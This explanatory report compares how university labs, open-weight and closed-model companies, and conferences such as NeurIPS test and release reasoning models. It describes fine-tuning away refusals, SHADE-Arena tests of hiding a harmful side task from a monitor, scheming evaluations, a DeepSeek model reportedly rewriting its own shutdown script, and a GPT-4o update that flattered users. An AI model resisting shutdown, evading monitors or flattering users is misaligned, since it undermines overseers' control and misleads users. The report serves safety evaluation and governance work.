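Stanford released Alpaca as a file of the differences between its weights and those of Meta's LLaMA. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in Alpaca, the file held 0.03. According to the instructions in Tatsu Lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, a user who had Meta's weights could add the differences back and recover Alpaca. The file was useless without LLaMA, so Stanford didn't have to distribute Meta's model, but the restriction was only as strong as Meta's control over copies of LLaMA.

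Taori and colleagues acknowledged from the start that users could get round the filter and watermark once the weights were out, but hoped these measures would help establish good habits. They also argued that publishing the weights would add little risk because the recipe was so simple. If they were right, closing the demo was a sensible way to stop running a poorly filtered public service, but it did little to keep the model from people who wanted it.

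### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, built by the Arc Institute with Stanford, Nvidia, Berkeley and other partners, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They wanted to keep an openly available model from helping anyone design dangerous human viruses.

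They checked the effect using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence:

perplexity = exp( −[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N] / N )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct letter at position i, given the letters before it. A model that guesses evenly among DNA's four letters has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives the correct letter a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Evo 2's perplexity was high on the excluded viruses. The model was also no help in predicting how mutations affect proteins in viruses that infect humans, and when the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random.

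The group then published the weights, the code and the dataset it had used. Excluding data from training is a more lasting restriction than a filter on a website, because every downloaded copy has the same gap, but Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round it. Researchers at Princeton, Scale AI and elsewhere later restored part of what the exclusion had removed. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, nevertheless consider the result too weak and unreliable for easy misuse.

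The exclusion was also narrow, since the training data included viruses that infect bacteria. In August 2026, Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that scientists had used Evo 2 to design a virus that kills *E. coli* bacteria. The work could lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections, though some scientists worry that the technology could be misused. Excluding all viruses would have prevented this work and any harm it might do.

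### Guidelines, gates, demos and delays

A group can release a reasoning model with conditions attached instead of withholding it. NeurIPS asks authors how they have protected high-risk models against misuse, and these conditions are among the safeguards they can describe.

Use guidelines mainly help people who intend to follow them. A hospital might decide against using Olmo 3 with patients after reading Ai2's statement about research and education, but an anonymous user who wants help with fraud will ignore it. If the rules are in the licence, the developer has a legal claim, but only against someone it can identify. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of these licences.

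A gated download requires people to apply for the weights. Solaiman considers gates useful as a barrier but unreliable, since an approved researcher can pass the files to colleagues. Gates become less reliable as the number of users grows. If each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and 92% with 500. A gate could therefore protect a model during a few weeks of testing by selected laboratories, but probably not for years of ordinary research use. Someone also has to judge the applications. OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners took extensive negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to many models.

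A hosted demo with filters gives a university group the most control, but only while there is no other way to use the model. If the group releases the weights on the same day, as with K2 Think, the filters protect only people who use the website. The filters still have some value, because most casual users will never run a 32B model themselves.

A group could also finish a model and wait before publishing it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, call this an embargo window and argue that it matters only if people use the time to fix problems. They want developers to state in advance what will end the wait, such as a completed audit. They expect some assessments of biological AI to take weeks or months, but a small reasoning model could need much less time. A laboratory could give the weights to two outside teams for two weeks, repair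 the model's refusals and then publish all the files. The repair might take only a few GPU-hours.

### Removing knowledge before training

Guidelines, gates and demos offer little protection once someone has an unrestricted copy of the model. Filtering the training data can still help, because it is hard to make a model reveal facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long a filtered model stays ignorant when someone tries to teach it the missing facts. The researchers came from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

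They trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One saw all the data, while others saw versions without documents related to biological threats. The full filter worked in two steps:

1. A program looked for words on a list of relevant technical terms. More than 90% of documents had too few of these words to need further checking.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the unwanted subject.

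This filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document that the word list caught, about 8% of the pre-training documents.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ai2 also uses. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

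The researchers then trained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by the best existing methods applied after pre-training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

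The Wikipedia result is encouraging for reasoning models because harmless training in mathematics and code can weaken refusals in a similar way. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't test reasoning training. If a laboratory distilled reasoning from a stronger model, that model's traces on biology questions could also reintroduce some of the missing knowledge, so the laboratory would have to filter those too.

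Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier methods, but the 300 million tokens involved are less than 0.06% of what each model had already been trained on. The researchers acknowledge that a determined attacker could have the resources to continue, though they think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to create and cover only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues published their models but not the documents they had filtered out.

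Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before each question. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text. This limits how much filtering could help with a model like the largest K2-Horizon, which MBZUAI trained to search for information.

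Filtering training data also does not teach a model to refuse requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. A filtered reasoning model might be unable to explain a dangerous laboratory technique but still write a convincing scam email, so it would also need safety tuning.

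Only groups that do their own pre-training, such as Ai2, MBZUAI and the Apertus consortium, can use the method. A laboratory that starts from Qwen gets whatever knowledge Alibaba left in the model.

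## How do AI companies handle the same decisions?

Like university groups, companies that publish their models' weights can't undo a release, so they are a closer comparison than companies that keep their weights private. One of them, Thinking Machines, described its release decision in some detail in 2026.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, founded in 2025 by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, about 140 times as many as OpenThinker3-7B. The company's first funding round raised $2 billion, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Like many university laboratories, though, Thinking Machines trained partly on the output of other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

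Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which appeared 16 days after the release, explains how the company decided to publish the weights. It started with three groups of internal tests:

- **Dangerous subjects.** These tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured what Inkling knew and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings.
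- **General misuse.** Testers asked for harmful content directly and also tried to misuse the model as an agent with software tools.
- **Text, images and audio.** Harmful requests in 17 languages each came with a harmless one that looked similar, so the company could measure over-refusal too.

The company reports that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models in all three groups, but gives no scores for them there. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does include three public safety scores, alongside those of eight other models. Two come from FORTRESS, which pairs harmful requests worded to get past safeguards with harmless requests on similar subjects. The third comes from StrongReject. Higher is better in every column, and these are seven of the nine models:

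| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, harmful | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

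All nine company models now pass StrongReject almost perfectly, scoring between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. Yong and Bach found that several university and company models complied with 60% to 95% of StrongReject requests after reasoning training. They graded answers more strictly, but the gap is far too large for that alone to explain.

The models differ much more on FORTRESS. Inkling did best of the open models on harmful requests, and better than Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 did best overall on harmful requests but worst by far on harmless ones, so closed models can also have the over-refusal problem that K2-V2 Instruct showed in Ai2's tests.

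Thinking Machines then gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling. Each tested a different area:

| Organization | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged against the company's rules for how the model should behave |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
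| Apollo Research | Scheming (secretly pursuing other aims), sabotage, and whether the model can tell that it is being tested |

Some of this testing used long, open-ended conversations, because problems such as a user's growing emotional dependence on the model may not show up in a single reply. Most of the university groups' testing consists of fixed benchmarks with one request and one answer, which would miss such problems.

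### Testing a model without its refusals

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Inkling to find out how dangerous it could become. The model card mentions "refusal-suppressed variants", which are copies altered to stop declining requests. The company needed to test these because anyone who has the weights can make the same change.

A little notation makes the reasoning clearer. Let C(θ) be the share of a set of dangerous tasks that a model with weights θ completes. The worst case is

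W(θ, b) = max C(θ′), over all weights θ′ that someone could reach from θ with a budget b

and a rough measure of what a release adds is

W(θ_new, b) − W(θ_old, b)

where θ_old is the most dangerous open model that people can already download. Suppose a new model completes 5% of the tasks as released and 40% once someone has removed its refusals. If the older model completes 38% after the same treatment, the release adds 2 percentage points. If the developer forgot to remove the older model's refusals and measured only 10%, the new model would seem to add 30 points.

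A developer can test only some of the ways to alter a model, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it measures. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits. One of the open questions it lists is how far safeguards degrade as an attacker uses more time, data or training effort.

For Inkling, the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Inkling's size makes misuse harder, because even the compressed version needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory. University models are usually far less capable, but a 7B model can run on a good home computer, so many more people can run a private copy.

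Thinking Machines admits in Inkling's model card that the model still sometimes complies with requests on harmful topics when they are worded indirectly or framed as role-play. The company recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave it out.

Thinking Machines has also staged its releases. It previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on the day it released Inkling, but held back the weights until it had tested them. On 5 November 2026 it offered a newer model, Inkling 2 Small, through its own fine-tuning service while keeping the weights closed. It planned to publish them the following week, once outside testing and red-teaming were complete (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Until then, the company could still withdraw the model. But it had announced a date before the testers finished, and a week leaves little time to repair and retest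 a 594-billion-parameter model if they find a serious problem.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had used the same approach a year earlier. Before releasing its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking puzzles. The altered models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" risk level. gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open models.

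OpenAI decided that releasing the weights would not substantially increase danger, and released them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that the decision relied on the company's internal framework and a standard that keeps changing, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

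Decisions based on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, have a problem because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose ten companies, one after another, each release a model that completes 2 percentage points more of the dangerous tasks than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully report a small increase, but together they have added 20 points. A fixed limit would eventually stop them, but someone would have to choose that limit.

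OpenAI also keeps most of its models closed, and it's less clear how often it runs worst-case tests on those. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI researcher argues that only OpenAI has committed to testing versions trained specially for a dangerous task, and that there is limited evidence it follows through. Closed models need these tests less urgently because outsiders can't freely retrain them, but the results would still show how dangerous a stolen copy could be.

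### DeepSeek's separate approval for weights

DeepSeek, whose R1 model supplied reasoning traces for many university projects, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now requires separate approvals to offer a model on its own service and to publish the weights, so a model can be approved for the service but not for weight release.

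DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with mediocre average scores could still be the most dangerous one available in a single area.

| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
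|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis of critical "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the level of the leading closed models | Proof of a documented safety margin below the critical thresholds, and approval by the committee |

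The ethics committee has at least seven members, and the people who test a model must be organizationally independent of those who manage its release. DeepSeek must also state in each future model card which risks it evaluated and why it published the model.

Under its policy, before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will retest the model without its website's filters, which downloaded copies lack. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organization Concordia AI reported that, in its tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

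A website's filters are easier to remove than a model's refusals because the filters are separate programs, while the refusals are in the weights. As ChinaTechNews describes it, DeepSeek's test removes the filters, which shows how the model behaves when someone first downloads it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines went further by training the model itself to be more dangerous. Unless DeepSeek does this too, it could underestimate what a skilled attacker would get the downloaded model to do.

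The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check why a model was placed in L2 rather than L3. But DeepSeek has stated in advance what would make it withhold weights. MBZUAI's summary for K2 Think V2 includes no such rule and doesn't define its "Critical" grade.

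Most university reasoning models would fall into L1 in all four areas, since they are smaller and weaker than the strongest open models. DeepSeek's rules would allow their release under standard procedures. A laboratory that adopted the same rules would mainly need to show that its model was weaker in each area, which is much less work than assessing a frontier model.

### What other open-weight companies report

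OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek are not typical. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) selected the ten organizations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that had released general-purpose text models in 2025. They checked the documentation of each organization's most popular model from that year for five safeguards that matter especially for open weights.

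| Safeguard | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training that makes safeguards harder to remove | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering, such as harmful fine-tuning | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged deployment | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to identify a model's copies and descendants | 0 of 10 |

Even when companies mention training data, they often say little about it. Alibaba and Google each give it one to three sentences for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some of the other mentions describe safety data used late in training, which does less to limit a model's knowledge than filtering its pre-training data would.

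The documentation for four of the ten models mentions none of the five. Three of these models, DeepSeek-R1, LG's EXAONE-Deep and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, come from companies. The fourth, LLaDA-8B, comes from a group at Renmin University of China and is the only university model of the ten.

Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may use a safeguard without reporting it. They also didn't judge how well the safeguards worked, and they left out measures that apply equally to closed models, such as ordinary safety tuning. They selected the models in October 2025, before Inkling was released. Even so, nine of the ten developers published no evidence that they had tested the most obvious way to misuse an open model.

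Lack of money does not explain this well. Casper and colleagues note that a fine-tuning attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of training steps. A developer can run a basic version of the attack for the same price. A thorough test costs much more, because results vary with the training data, learning rate and method of attack. Companies also have a commercial reason not to test too closely, because safeguards against tampering are difficult to build and the test results are rarely flattering.

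In a larger study, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the model cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What the developer provides | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
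| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

The three-quarters figure may include safety fields that contain very little. Chae and colleagues found that cards often give general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures or the attacks that make the model less safe. They also searched the documentation for safety-related words, though this method can't distinguish test results from disclaimers. Words related to information security appeared for 288 models, and words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256.

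A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words its documentation contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google writing more about safety and Alibaba less. Each company seems to follow its own habits regardless of how many people depend on the model.

Companies also rarely explain in their model cards which other models influenced a model through distillation or synthetic data. University groups do better. The OpenThoughts group, for example, named both OpenThinker3's base model and its teacher.

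### What closed-model companies publish

A company with closed weights can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month and OpenAI could not take back.

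The main public record of a closed model's safety is its system card, and companies organize these cards differently. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups its tests into abuse potential, concerning propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and dual-use capabilities, which could serve good or bad purposes. xAI connects these groups to particular dangers. For example, a terrorist who wants help with a chemical weapon needs a model with advanced scientific knowledge, whereas a model that escaped human control would need to manipulate people and hack systems.

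By 2026, some system cards included tests of whether a model could sabotage its developer's work or fool its safety tests. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's card for that model, discusses two of these tests. One, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it has to hide from a monitor. Earlier Claude models sometimes failed because they mentioned the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

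The other test measured whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic reported that it had not drawn out the model's full ability, so the result deserved little confidence. Good system cards include admissions like this, but university papers seldom do. None of the five university-linked releases in the sample reports a sabotage test.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that developers measure safety privately and against standards they set themselves. A company decides which tests to run, when to stop looking for problems and how to describe the results, so a long system card can make the testing look more independent than it is. University groups have the same freedom, but those that publish the weights and the test program make it easier for others to repeat the work.

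### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers find problems that companies have missed. In the newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, including those meant to stop the models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. FAR.AI then worked with both companies to reduce the risk.

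Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments still depend too much on the AI companies being assessed. Most use only public information and public products. When a company gives deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence what the evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which conduct such assessments and could gain from more of them, but also know the contracts at first hand.

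They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the best current practice in January 2026, evaluators rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the next level, evaluators see more private information and assess the whole company. At the highest, evaluators could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

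Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

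OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. These arrangements meet some of the objections in *Frontier AI Auditing*, though the companies still choose which assessors to admit.

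A university group that publishes everything doesn't need most of these arrangements, because outsiders can examine the model without a contract and publish whatever they find. They need the group's cooperation only to test the model before release.

### Money, staff and choice

Resources explain some of the difference between companies and universities. A laboratory with three doctoral students can't employ specialists in biological weapons, or test harmful requests in 17 languages with text, images and audio. Realistic tests of a model as an agent need simulated networks and people to maintain them. Having four outside organizations work on one release would probably cost more than many student projects spend on the model.

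Other steps take so little effort that leaving them out is a choice. Running StrongReject on a finished 7B model takes little computing time. A group can remove the refusals from its own model with a short fine-tuning run, do the same to the original Qwen model, and compare the two. It can also write down beforehand what result would delay the release, which takes almost no work and makes that result harder to ignore. Two students can divide the work so that the one who tests the model isn't the one most eager to publish it.

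Companies generally choose to disclose less than university groups about how they made a model. Thinking Machines describes Inkling's training data as a mixture of public, purchased and synthetic material, and also publishes a separate summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Inkling* (2026) scores the general information section of that summary at about 77 out of 100 for completeness and 46 for clarity. OpenAI's 2026 system card, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, describes its data in similarly broad terms, as public internet text, material from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers.

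Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data, so researchers can search it for examples that might explain why the model refuses a request. They can't do this for Inkling or GPT-5.5 Instant. Companies can afford to publish their training data, but they have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private.

The table compares the three kinds of developer. "University groups" covers the releases already discussed, including those from the nonprofit Ai2 and the university institute MBZUAI.

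| Decision | University groups | Companies that release weights | Companies with closed models | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests | From one average score to ten benchmarks at each training stage | Three public scores for Inkling; often only general warnings elsewhere | Usually part of a long system card | Choice, since many tests are public and cheap |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Multiple-choice questions at most | Realistic tasks for Inkling; biology and hacking tasks for gpt-oss | Dangerous abilities, and sometimes sabotage | Money and specialist staff |
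| Outside testers before release | None reported in the sample of five | Four organizations for Inkling | Contracted testers; embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Money, but also time set aside before release |
| Tests with refusals trained away | None reported in the sample of five | gpt-oss and Inkling; rare elsewhere | A commitment from OpenAI, with limited evidence of follow-through | Choice for a basic test, money for a thorough one |
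| Rule for releasing or withholding | No published threshold | Marginal risk at Thinking Machines; three tiers at DeepSeek | Varies, and the company can still withdraw the model | Choice |
| Training data | Usually published, at least for the group's own training | Usually described in general terms | Described in general terms | Choice, for commercial and legal reasons |
| Training code and checkpoints | Code usually published; many checkpoints from Ai2 and MBZUAI | Usually only finished weights | Neither | Choice |

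## What do conferences ask of authors who release a model?

Academic researchers depend on publishing papers at a few selective conferences, so these conferences have some influence over how a university group releases a model, but only if the group submits a paper about it. MBZUAI published K2 Think V2 with an announcement and a model card, neither of which needed a conference's approval.

NeurIPS, where the Absolute Zero paper appeared in 2025, has asked authors to fill in a checklist since 2021. It developed the checklist with dozens of researchers and borrowed from an earlier reproducibility checklist, model cards, and other conferences' ethics questions (NeurIPS, 2021).

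### The NeurIPS code and checklist

The main track handbook for NeurIPS (2026) includes a Code of Ethics with a clause on responsible release. If a model has a high risk of misuse, authors should release it with safeguards "to allow for controlled use of the model", such as a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. Another clause encourages authors to make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine them.

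The code also says that a licence should state the model's intended use and limitations, to prevent misuse. A group that followed this clause exactly couldn't use the Apache 2.0 licence, which Ai2 and MBZUAI use, or call its model open source.

The checklist is part of the paper template and has 16 questions. NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that lack it without reviewing them. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The answers are visible to reviewers, ethics reviewers and the area chairs who lead the discussion of each paper. NeurIPS publishes the final answers with the paper.

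Four questions matter most for a group that releases a model:

| Question | What authors have to say | What the guidance says about "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Whether the paper gives all the information needed to reproduce its main results | Reviewers will not look on it favourably if the paper has experiments |
| 5. Data and code | Whether the data and code are open, with adequate instructions | Acceptable |
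| 10. Broader impacts | Whether the paper discusses good and bad effects on society | Authors should explain why |
| 11. Safeguards | Whether the paper describes safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse | No specific warning |

On all 16 questions, "Yes" is usually better than "No", but a properly justified "No" is fine, and neither "No" nor "N/A" is generally grounds for rejection.

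Question 11 gives pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples of high-risk releases. The wording leaves unclear whether all pre-trained language models count as high-risk or only some. If all do, almost every group that releases a reasoning model should describe its safeguards. Otherwise, a group can decide that its own model is harmless and answer "N/A", which here means the paper "poses no such risks".

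NeurIPS suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as safeguards. It acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult to provide and that many papers don't need them, but asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

None of the 16 questions asks whether the authors tested the model's safety. A group could answer "Yes" to question 11 by pointing to a paragraph of usage guidelines, even if it had never sent its model a harmful request. Guha and colleagues went beyond the checklist's requirements when they measured OpenThinker's harmfulness. The checklist also has no question about worrying behaviour during training, such as that in the trace Zhao and colleagues chose to publish.

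### Safeguards and access

According to the guidance on question 4, authors whose main contribution is a new model should give others a way to use or recreate it. Publishing the weights is the simplest way to do this, but authors who publish them without conditions have little to describe under question 11.

A group could answer "Yes" to both questions by requiring people to apply for access to its weights. NeurIPS lets authors limit access to a model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to check the results.

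However, a group that withholds its weights and recipe risks annoying reviewers, while a group that releases everything without safeguards can admit this in one sentence and expect no penalty. Running an application form for access also takes time and makes the model less popular with other researchers, and the rules do nothing to offset this.

Publishing the recipe while withholding the weights would also satisfy question 4, but it offers little protection when training is as cheap as it was for Alpaca.

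Anonymous review makes it harder to gate access to a model. Authors and reviewers aren't supposed to know each other's names, and NeurIPS makes authors responsible for making sure reviewers can open any link anonymously. A form that asks for a name and a university would break this rule. Authors can't attach the model either, because the limit for supplementary files is 100 MB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7B model are about 14 GB, or 140 times the limit.

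In practice, reviewers mostly judge a model from the paper. They don't have to read supplementary material, and NeurIPS tells authors to treat appendices as optional reading. A reviewer could therefore recommend accepting a paper like *OpenThoughts*, which reports its safety results in an appendix, without learning that the model had become more harmful.

### When reviewers raise an ethical concern

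NeurIPS sends a paper to ethics review if a reviewer or area chair flags it for a possible violation of the code. Answering "No" to question 11 doesn't automatically trigger a review. The review form lists "Safety and security" as one of several kinds of major concern.

The steps are as follows:

1. A reviewer or area chair flags the paper.
2. Ethics reviewers read it and write comments.
3. The authors see the comments and can respond.
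4. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account when they decide on the paper.

Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

NeurIPS tells reviewers that a request for ethics review means the concern, if correct, would justify rejection. A small mathematics model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the model it came from probably doesn't meet that threshold, especially if the original model is already public.

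Reviewers can also raise a problem without an ethics review if it is already clear to them. One example in the handbook is a paper that does not discuss how people could misuse its method. The area chair can then ask for changes to the final version, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. This route seems to suit most reasoning models better, because the usual fault is a missing discussion or test, which authors can add.

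NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate violations after publication. It can withdraw a paper's published status, inform the authors' universities and other conferences, or impose sanctions at future conferences. These penalties could seriously damage a young researcher's career.

Under the handbook, reviewers should reward authors, not punish them, for being open about limitations and possible harm. A group that measures and reports a high harmfulness rate should therefore be no worse off than one that never measured it. Reviewers may not always follow this advice, however, and a group with a deadline may prefer not to take the risk.

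### Two groups, two answers

Two papers on reasoning models show how authors answer question 11 of the NeurIPS checklist. These examples may not be typical, and a paper with a completed checklist wasn't necessarily accepted by NeurIPS.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote *LEAD* at the University of Texas at Dallas, Emory and two other American universities, with one independent researcher. Their method uses reinforcement learning to shorten reasoning traces without making the answers worse. The model attempts each problem several times, and the average length of the correct attempts becomes the target. For example, if the correct attempts have 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens, the target is 800. Attempts closer to the target receive higher rewards during training.

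The group released its code and trained models. It answered "No" to question 11, explaining that it released them "without additional access restrictions or dedicated model-level safeguards". It answered "Yes" to question 10 and discussed possible harms in an appendix. Shorter traces give people less to inspect, and reasoning that takes less compute also reduces the compute needed for harmful uses. The group advised users to keep the safeguards of the underlying model.

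*SATURN*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at Peking University and Tsinghua, trains models on logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The model gets a formula such as "(A or not B) and (B or C)" and has to find values that make it true, such as A and C true and B false. A program can produce any number of these puzzles, make them gradually harder and check the answers instantly.

This group also released its code, data and models, and cited the release in its answer to question 4. It answered "NA" to question 11, saying that the work "does not involve the release of high-risk models or datasets". It also answered "NA" to question 10, saying that the paper involves no direct deployment or application.

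| | LEAD | SATURN |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Mainly DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B and 7B |
| Training | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles |
| Trained models released | Yes | Yes |
| Question 10, broader impacts | Yes | NA |
| Question 11, safeguards | No | NA |

The two releases are very similar, but the answers differ. Wei and colleagues accepted that the question applied to them and admitted that they had added no safeguards, while Liu and colleagues decided that it didn't apply. Under the current guidance, reviewers could accept either answer.

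SATURN's "NA" is hard to defend. Guha and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model already had a harmfulness rate of 30.5% on HarmBench, and a language model that solves logic puzzles can still write a phishing email. SATURN's makers may well be right that their version adds little risk, since anyone could already download DeepSeek's, but that doesn't mean the model can't be misused.

LEAD's advice also has a weakness, because users can keep a separate filter but can't keep refusals that the group's own training may already have eroded. LEAD's main evaluation covers five mathematics benchmarks, which don't measure refusals.

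Running a safety benchmark would have added little computing time to either project. Training LEAD's 1.5B model took about 30 hours on four GPUs.

### ACL Rolling Review and ICML

Many papers on language models go to conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), such as EMNLP. These conferences share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, whose checklist is largely based on the NeurIPS one but differs in ways that matter for a model release.

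| | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | A question on positive and negative effects | A question on potential risks, which every author must answer |
| Safeguards for a risky model | A separate question | No separate question; the guidance mentions gated release as one way to reduce risk |
| Access to a new model | Authors should give others a way to use it or recreate it | No such question |
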